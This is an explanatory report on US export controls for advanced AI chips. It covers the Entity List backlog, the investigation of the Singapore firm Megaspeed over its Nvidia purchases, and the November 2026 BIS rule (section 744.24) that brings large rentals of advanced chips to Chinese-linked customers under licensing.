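*Evidence.* Officials need time to connect a new company with a prohibited buyer, and a listing made too early may rest on little more than a shared address. Weak evidence can also cause legal trouble. The Defense Department briefly removed the sensor maker Hesai from its own list after Hesai sued. But the committee had reportedly already voted on the companies in the backlog, so a majority considered the evidence sufficient. The need for evidence would explain delays before a vote, including the delay in listing the dozens of alleged chip resellers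 if the committee had not yet considered them. After a long wait between the vote and publication, officials may have to check addresses and owners again because they change.

A published entry tells a company that officials are watching it. The company can then move its stock, destroy records or order under another name, so investigators may prefer to let it continue for a while. BIS gives no advance notice of a listing, which reduces the opportunity to stockpile but does not keep an investigation secret once the listing is public. The November 2026 listings took effect when the rule went on public inspection, two days before its formal publication, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

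This could justify waiting in a particular criminal case, such as the one the Justice Department was leading against Megaspeed. No official has said that BIS delayed a listing for this reason. It probably does not explain the whole backlog, because investigators would have to need secrecy about more than 100 companies at once. Reuters had also named DeepSeek and CXMT in June, which left little secrecy to protect in their cases.

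Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill, introduced that year, to speed up consideration of proposed changes. Faster votes would help with companies the committee has not yet considered, but would not speed up the listing of those it has already approved, which requires a deadline for publication. The deadline could let the President postpone an entry for diplomatic reasons, but he would have to make that decision himself instead of leaving it to the department that drafts the notice.

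## Megaspeed, a large buyer investigated for two years before it was listed

The pause in listings ended on 23 November 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. By then, Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. The Commerce Department had been investigating it for about two years, and Nvidia says it had refused to sell to the company for 17 months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. The case became front-page news only that November.

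### How an unknown company became an Nvidia partner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. It was inactive until March 2023, when it took its present name and Alice Huang became a director. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes 7Road as a gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Megaspeed and 7Road reportedly separated in 2023. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, now owns Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

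A supplier could have learned some of this from the Singapore company register, which records former names. A company with almost no trading history that suddenly wants thousands of AI servers also resembles a customer with little or no business background, which is one of BIS's standard red flags.

Nvidia nevertheless made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. The Business Times cites a Financial Times report that Megaspeed used its relationship with the Chinese technology group Alibaba to win that status. If so, Nvidia saw a large Chinese customer as evidence that Megaspeed could fill its data centres, though an export screener would have asked more questions because of that customer.

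It is unclear what else Nvidia checked. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that he did not know or recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Megaspeed was a very large customer, so a chief executive might be expected to know more about it than about most.

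According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, Megaspeed had by then bought most of its chips through the American branch of a Chinese company rather than directly from Nvidia. The Chinese company was already under sanctions for supplying China's military. The description fits Inspur, whose subsidiaries caused much confusion after 2023. Even the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted such a branch automatically, because the rule excludes companies formed in the United States.

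### The sums

Reports of Megaspeed's purchases range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, partly because they count different things. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives the fullest count of chips. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes the internal records, reviewed by Reuters, that are the source of the $13.3 billion figure. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) summarises Malaysian trade records, obtained by Bloomberg, that give a figure for a single month.

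| Amount | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Purchases through a Malaysian subsidiary, as known in October 2025 | The *New York Times*, in TBPN Digest |
| More than $4 billion | Chips and equipment bought since the change of name, from trade records | CNN, in Scripps News |
| $4.6–4.8 billion, with over 136,000 chips | Nvidia hardware acquired since 2023 | EconoTimes |
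| $787 million, for at least 17,544 chips | Imports into Malaysia in November 2025 alone | Bloomberg, in Stanciuc |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts recorded in 2024 and 2025 | Reuters, in Head Topics |

The middle figures are roughly consistent, since at $4.7 billion for 136,000 chips, Megaspeed would have paid a plausible $35,000 or so per chip, including the servers. The $13.3 billion is a total of contracts and doesn't show the value of chips delivered, because some contracts may never have led to a delivery. The records behind it cover 110 internal approvals, including customer deposits and loans as well as equipment orders, so the same machines may also be counted more than once.

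### What officials and Nvidia knew

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments published a joint statement on the investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out its points. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, identified as Alice Huang in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

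The *New York Times* had already reported an earlier inspection. According to an Arabic summary of its investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Officials worried that someone would ship it elsewhere after the official left. They also suspected that other chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

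| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7Road International becomes Megaspeed | Anyone who checked the company register |
| September 2024 | BIS finds boxed equipment in Malaysia | BIS, then Nvidia and two foreign governments |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks for Nvidia's sales records | Commerce and Nvidia |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops sales; BIS visits Megaspeed in Singapore | Nvidia knew of the ban; BIS, Singapore and Megaspeed knew of the visit |
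| October 2025 | The *New York Times* reports the investigation; Senator Tom Cotton asks Commerce to investigate | The public |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports more Nvidia chips into Malaysia | Customs officials and users of trade data |
| November 2026 | Nvidia's ban becomes public; BIS lists Megaspeed | The public |

Another supplier checking Megaspeed between June and October 2025 would have had almost none of this information. The government had not listed Megaspeed, and Nvidia, the company best placed to judge, still named it as a cloud partner. According to Stanciuc, Megaspeed was still an official partner on 10 November 2026, long after Nvidia had supposedly stopped selling to it. A buyer on Nvidia's internal refusal list could therefore cite Nvidia's public endorsement, which is a worse contradiction than the outdated entry for Aperia.

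It is also unclear when Commerce learned of the ban. A senator asked Jensen Huang when Nvidia had told the department, and Huang said he did not know, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*.

### Renting chips and sending them to China

Megaspeed is suspected of giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips, which it could have done in two ways. It may have kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers over the internet. This was largely lawful before the November 2026 rule on renting out chips, unless the parties knew of a prohibited use such as weapons development. Or it may have sent chips into China without a licence, which was illegal throughout.

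There is strong evidence that Megaspeed did business with Alibaba, a Chinese group. Reuters found that some of Megaspeed's largest recorded transactions were with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. One was a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit may have covered the full price of the hardware.

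The Business Times quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance and took some of their assets as security. The same person called such prepayments common in the industry. Lenders and large tenants do finance data centres this way, but this makes customers harder to distinguish from owners. If Apex had bought the machines itself, the seller would have needed a licence, because Apex's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If Megaspeed had defaulted and Apex had seized the servers, that transfer would probably have needed one too.

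The same headquarters test could have made sales to Megaspeed itself unlawful. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, Nvidia and server makers needed a licence for every advanced chip they sold it, even if the chip never left Malaysia. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licences. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, takes the guidance as a sign that American firms had been making such sales. No official has publicly said that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent after it left 7Road.

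Evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China is weaker. The records Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China, who ultimately used the computing power, or whether Chinese firms used it remotely. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Jensen Huang conceded at the same hearing that people had smuggled Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed did so, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

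Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, has cooperated with Commerce inspections and has hired an American law firm to verify its compliance. It also says Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to challenge it.

### What the inspections could establish

An end-use check works best when the inspector has a complete list of serial numbers, sees every machine, and can return later. None of the Megaspeed inspections described so far seems to have met all three conditions.

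Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia teams visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims of diversion. Some equipment was still boxed and awaiting installation, a problem BIS had also met in September 2024. An inspector cannot confirm what a sealed box contains, and boxed servers are much easier to move than installed ones. There can be an innocent reason for the boxes, since large orders often arrive before a building has enough power and cooling to run the servers.

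Inspectors can often detect empty server boxes by opening a few at random if many are empty. If 100 of the 1,000 boxes in a warehouse are empty, inspectors who open 20 at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one empty box. With only ten empty boxes, the chance drops to about 18%. Neither figure applies if the owner chooses which boxes they may open. A refusal to open boxes is therefore more informative than a successful count of the ones on display, and Huang gave such a refusal as the reason for the June 2025 ban. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some boxes.

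The inventory was also incomplete. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. An inspector could match every serial number on such a list and still not learn of the other 50,000. Huang had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but it may have counted only those on the list. If the missing 50,000 are part of the total of 136,000, the list omitted more than a third of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found.

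Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. They may have known the equipment under another company's name, or Nvidia's list of sites may have been wrong. Nvidia declined to comment. Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, so any count of machines there will soon be out of date.

The June 2025 government check took place in Singapore, while most of the known hardware was in Malaysia and Indonesia. Officials could question the people in charge and look at documents, but not count the servers. According to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, Singapore's police later concluded that Alice Huang had been one of the company's main controllers and had deliberately understated her role. They warned her and barred her from the country, but did not find enough evidence that she had made false statements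 about server purchases. Their investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue.

BIS can't make many such visits. It has long relied on one export control officer in Singapore to cover Southeast Asia, though agents from elsewhere can join an investigation and it may since have added staff. In the early 2020s it did somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, across all controlled products. Even if 200 of those were in Southeast Asia, repeated visits to a dozen data centres would use up a noticeable share of them.

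The government cites penalties when its enforcement is criticized. BIS's annual report puts them at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But $95 million of the 2025 total came from one company that had sold chip-design tools to listed parties. Penalties reflect the cases BIS has closed and are weak evidence of its capacity to inspect warehouses. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), high staff turnover and a long government shutdown had slowed the agency's licensing work.

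### Imports after Nvidia's ban

Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 and has not lifted the ban, according to an Nvidia spokesman. Five months later, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, according to trade records Bloomberg obtained. That is about 17 times as many as in the illustrative order.

Commerce has allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. That probably does not explain the imports, because the chips cost about $45,000 each and would amount to an eighth of all the chips Megaspeed had reportedly acquired. They can't have been old stock either, since GB300 systems first reached customers in July 2025. But Megaspeed may have ordered them before the ban from a server maker that then completed the delivery.

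Server makers are the most likely explanation, since most of Nvidia's data centre chips reach buyers through them. An internal refusal list stops Nvidia's own staff from accepting an order, but it stops a server maker only if Nvidia tells the company about the ban and can enforce it, for example by threatening to withhold chips. Speaking about smuggling in general, Huang said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer".

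The buyer may also have used a different name. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered the subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. A list with only the Singapore company's name would not stop an order from Speedmatrix. Both explanations could be true, since a server maker could have sold to a subsidiary.

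Customs records can also be wrong about a product or its buyer, and no one outside Bloomberg appears to have verified these. The server maker's invoice and the serial numbers would show whether they are right. Gigabyte took only three days to trace the rack that journalists had found in Shanghai, so Nvidia and its partners should be able to find out who supplied 17,544 chips.

Nvidia's explanations for the ban make the discrepancy harder to resolve. In November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. In Stanciuc's account, it did not mention that it had already cut Megaspeed off. In about August 2026 Teter reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. Four months later Huang told senators about the boxes. All three statements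 could be true if Nvidia tightened a partial ban over time, but then the claim that it halted everything in June 2025 would be wrong.

### The dispute over blame

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames both Commerce and Nvidia. He complained that Commerce controlled the listing, and he asked on CNBC whether Nvidia had known its client and made a real effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". That description goes beyond the public evidence, because Megaspeed ran data centres and had a very large customer.

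Commerce responds that it opened the investigation, sought the records and sent agents to Singapore. The joint statement does not explain why BIS took until November 2026 to list the company. Secrecy is a poor explanation, since Megaspeed knew about the investigation by June 2025 and newspapers had reported it by October. A better explanation is the general halt on listings, reportedly imposed to avoid a clash with China.

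Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 November 2026 that his department had delayed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department. Teter had called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask whether BIS had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. RedState, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the Justice Department later asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. Singapore's authorities held Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers, but two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited.

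Huang told the House committees that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had kept restricted chips from any buyer it thought was passing them to China or planned to (full text in CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). The law requires more than acting on what a supplier believes, because officials can infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts, and a supplier could sincerely trust a customer while ignoring warning signs.

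Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". After Teter's testimony, Mast said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast's remarks are a politician's opinions, not legal findings. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University, however, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done everything in its power and still been evaded by a sophisticated customer.

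Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia therefore had months of warning before its ban in June 2025, one month after Commerce asked for its records. An inquiry is a good reason to resolve doubts about a customer before the next shipment, even though it does not prove that the customer is diverting chips.

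Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has set up a committee on export controls. Nvidia has also introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

### What each missing record would have changed

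A complete ownership record would have mattered most in 2023 and 2024, before most of the sales. If it had shown a Chinese parent company, Nvidia and the server makers would have needed licences, and BIS could have stopped the purchases without proving any diversion. If it had shown Alice Huang, an individual, as the controller, the need for a licence would have been less clear, because the licence test depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on its controller's nationality. Access to Singapore's closed register of controllers might not have revealed her role, since even the police had to investigate to establish it.

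A list of Megaspeed's customers would have revealed Apex and its prepayments. The list would not have made the sales illegal, since Alibaba's subsidiary was allowed to rent the chips. But a supplier could then have asked who would control the servers and what would happen to them if Megaspeed failed to pay. The list would probably have ended at Apex, so investigators would have needed Apex's records or technical logs from the data centres to learn whether Apex used the computing itself or passed it to others in Alibaba's group.

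Nvidia's ban bound mainly Nvidia, whereas an earlier listing would have bound every supplier under US jurisdiction. BIS could arguably have justified a listing by the summer of 2025. When it did act, it cited only a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The boxed equipment and the refused inspection already pointed to such a risk. If BIS had listed the right companies that summer, the $787 million shipment in November 2025 would probably have needed a licence and would very likely not have received one.

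Once the Affiliates Rule was suspended, listing Megaspeed International alone would not have automatically covered Speedmatrix or the other subsidiaries. BIS avoided this problem in 2026 by naming them separately.

Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports McGuire's claim that even the 2026 listing has "ZERO effect", because BIS did not apply a provision that extends US controls to more foreign-made goods. The omission matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. But his conclusion is probably too strong now that the November 2026 rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The omission would have been a more serious problem in 2025, before that rule.

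If Nvidia had shared its refusal list, server makers would have known in June 2025 that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed. This would have been the quickest of the four remedies, since it needed no vote by several agencies and no access to foreign registers. The entry's value would have depended on the reason given, because a refusal to let inspectors open boxes would have been a red flag for any other supplier, but bad publicity would not. Megaspeed would also have needed a way to dispute the entry, as would any company on a shared list.

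Nvidia could at least have told BIS about the refused inspection. The Chip Security Act, one of two export control bills with bipartisan support in December 2026, would have required exporters, as introduced, to report credible information that licensed chips had been moved or diverted. A customer's refusal to open its boxes might not meet that standard, and the requirement might not cover sales that needed no licence.

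## The November 2026 rule on renting out advanced chips

If Megaspeed kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, it was in a business that BIS had long treated as outside export control. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

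That opinion mattered much more after October 2022, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the best AI chips. The 2023 controls covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips went, but did not specify whether that included chips the entity only rented. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, as data centres there supplied computing power to China.

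### The first restrictions on renting

BIS began to move away from its old position on 13 May 2025, when it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a new red flag for anyone supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS was concerned that the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign cloud company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warned that BIS might treat a company's failure to update its compliance policies as an aggravating factor.

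The guidance still allowed a supplier to rent chips to Chinese companies if it satisfied itself that the model had no prohibited use. That is hard to establish for a general-purpose model, because the same model can answer questions from a retailer's customers and sort intercepted messages for an army.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case licensing for direct sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100. One condition is that the ultimate consignee in China must screen its remote users. Without it, a Chinese cloud company with a licence could rent its H200s to a military laboratory that could never have got a licence itself. But the bureau is relying on a Chinese company to apply American restrictions to its own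 customers.

Some companies reportedly limited this business themselves, Nvidia by capping how much Chinese business its partners could take on and Oracle by cancelling a lease to Tencent, the Chinese internet company. A cap like Nvidia's works only if the partner knows which of its customers are Chinese. This is easy to tell when a company like Tencent leases in its own name, but much harder when it leases through an intermediary.

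### Section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 19 November 2026 brought large rentals of advanced chips under licensing. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. Following an executive order, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI".

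The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it has knowledge that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its head office there. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides one.

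National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much without a licence, at 26,900,000 TPP a year. The May 2025 guidance directed suppliers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 eight-chip H100 servers draw about one megawatt before cooling.

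The threshold measures how much computing power the customers can use at once. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day is over it, while one that rents 700 for three years is under it and gets more than 750 times as much computing. Egan and Heim's proposal counted total operations instead, so it would have treated the second customer as the larger one. The limit still constrains very large training runs, because a company limited to 757 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

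The regulation uses the plural "companies", which suggests that a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to all its covered customers. Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would then together exceed the limit. Katten recommends tracking computing power by customer group, which would miss this combined total. Until BIS clarifies the point, counting all covered customers together is the safer reading.

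Operators also have to combine "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the limit by placing 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one system. But if a customer rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators, each operator sees a customer below the limit. If the customer then connects the sites for one training run, they might count as linked, but the operators may not know about the connection. This is the structuring problem from the 2024 cloud proposal, and the new rule does not require operators to compare their customers with those of other operators.

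The licence requirement depends on where the chips are going. Once a data centre exceeds the limit, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send it even one more covered server, whether or not the Chinese customer will use that server. A Chinese tenant could therefore make it harder for an operator to get new equipment for all its other customers.

Chips that are already installed can also need a licence. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a "transfer (in-country)", so an operator that starts renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company must get authorisation even though the chips have not moved. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about this requirement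 and keep a record of the warning.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent 20,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, although it would need a licence to use 758 in Japan. The 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers would have closed part of this gap, but it is dormant.

### Recommender systems and existing customers

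A data centre does not need a licence for computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things to users. It does not qualify if it can generate new text, images, video or software, or includes a model that can. The party relying on the exemption must report the Chinese customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made.

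An operator would struggle to verify the "exclusively" condition from outside, because it can learn little about what a model does from billing and hardware data. A retailer could use the same chips to rank products by day and train a chatbot at night. The operator would need a contractual promise and perhaps some access to the system, which the customer may refuse.

BIS also left the exemption unclear. Katten notes that the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, while the regulatory text exempts them altogether. The regulatory text would normally prevail, but Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

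The same 90 days apply to other operators that were already providing covered customers with computing power above the limit. They must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so a slow decision could interrupt a lawful service. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. If the customer and the use are unchanged, it is hard to see what transfer has taken place. BIS has practical leverage because most of these operators will want more American chips.

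### The older control that BIS now reads more broadly

BIS also claimed that the 2023 controls had always restricted some rentals. It considers an export to be "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or will remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that this control "is not, and has never been limited only to" deliveries to Chinese companies. BIS advised anyone who had broken it to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty.

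An operator therefore has to check both the share of its computing power that goes to Chinese companies and the amount. In these examples a single Chinese company rents H100s:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | Control that applies, on BIS's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 750 | 73% | 11,874,000 | The older one |
| 1,024 | 800 | 78% | 12,665,600 | Both |
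| 10,000 | 750 | 7.5% | 11,874,000 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31,664,000 | The new one |

A small data centre can't avoid the controls by keeping its Chinese customer just below 758 chips. The older control is also stricter, because BIS generally presumes that it will deny licences for chips going to Chinese companies, apart from the January 2026 exception for less powerful chips. Under section 744.24, BIS decides case by case, even for Blackwell chips. So a Chinese company has a better chance of a licence if it rents a minority of a large data centre than if it takes over a small one.

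Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", which seems fair. A company that had read the 2009 opinion and its 2014 confirmation had good reason to think renting was lawful. As recently as 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that, until further notice, its guidance of that date did not require them to stop using their chips. This applied only to operators who were otherwise complying with the EAR, so BIS could answer that it never approved rentals to China. But if BIS thought a common business was illegal, that guidance was an obvious opportunity to tell those operators.

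The broader reading could matter for Megaspeed because of its agreements with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. If suppliers knew that the subsidiary would use more than half of a data centre, BIS could argue that they needed a licence in 2024 or 2025. The known records do not show that the subsidiary used that much.

### What a supplier must now obtain

Under BIS's general guidance, a supplier can usually accept what a customer tells it unless there is a red flag. Under section 744.24, however, a supplier is expected to obtain "sufficient information" about the foreign data centre's own KYC checks and to be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether any of the data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country.

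If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes that the supplier has knowledge of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Normally BIS would have to show that the supplier had that knowledge.

The checks cover more than the licence requirement. That requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the checks must also look for ownership and control by people located in restricted countries. For example, they would pick up a Singapore company owned by an engineer in Beijing, even if its headquarters really is in Singapore. BIS says the wider search is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

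Lawyers disagree about what follows when the checks find such an owner. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies owned or controlled from restricted countries as covered customers. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. The licence requirement refers only to headquarters, so a Chinese owner might instead be a red flag that the supplier must investigate. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, which has a 50% ownership test, these checks set no percentage threshold.

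### How the facts travel

Chips pass from the maker to a server company, then to a reseller, then to a data centre operator. The operator may rent them to a cloud reseller, which rents them to the final user. Information about that user has to travel back along the same chain, and every company in it has reasons to withhold some of what it knows.

The final user knows what it is computing and for whom. The cloud reseller may know only a company name, an email address and a payment card. It may also want to keep its customer list from the operator, which could offer those customers a lower price. The operator can see the IP addresses that connect to its machines, but these may all belong to the reseller if the reseller manages the accounts.

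The file that reaches the chip reseller may be only a one-page statement that the operator screens its customers and found no Chinese owners. Nobody has defined what counts as "sufficient". A careful supplier would ask how the operator identified its largest customers, which registers it used and what it did about resellers. The operator might reasonably hesitate to answer, because some server companies and chip makers sell cloud services too.

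The supplier's information about customers also goes out of date. If an operator replaces 5% of its customers each month, about a quarter of those in the original file will have left after six months. The supplier's knowledge matters at the time of the transaction, so it has to update the file only if it makes another shipment, while the operator has to notice changes in its customers straight away.

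*Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, a 2026 Legal 500 article, advises companies to check who benefits from the computing, not just who signs the contract. Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale and use by companies from restricted countries, and that let the operator audit, suspend and terminate a customer. Audit rights only help if the operator uses them. Katten also advises lenders to examine such contracts, because a data centre that loses its main tenant to a licensing problem may be unable to repay its loan.

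### Three customers

Suppose an operator in Japan has 5,000 H100s and wants to buy the 1,024 in the illustrative order. It has no Chinese customers so far. Three companies each ask to rent 800 H100s, or 12,665,600 TPP per company.

The Singapore firm is covered because company registers show that its ultimate parent is a mainland Chinese group, which holds it through a Hong Kong company. The result would be the same if the group had its headquarters in Hong Kong, which these rules treat as part of China. The operator needs a licence to rent the firm 800 chips, and the reseller needs one to deliver the new servers if it knows about the deal. If the operator rents the firm only 750 chips, neither company needs a licence under section 744.24, but a second Chinese customer renting just ten chips would take the combined total over the limit.

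An Australian company with Australian owners might rent advanced chips to train a model for a manufacturer in Shenzhen. Its ownership records would show no link to China, but BIS's introduction to the rule extends it to customers outside the restricted countries that train models for companies headquartered in those countries, take part in training such models or provide models to those companies. The contract between the Australian company and its client would show whether the rule applies, but no register contains it. The operator therefore has to ask what the computing is for and who the client is, and rely on getting an honest answer.

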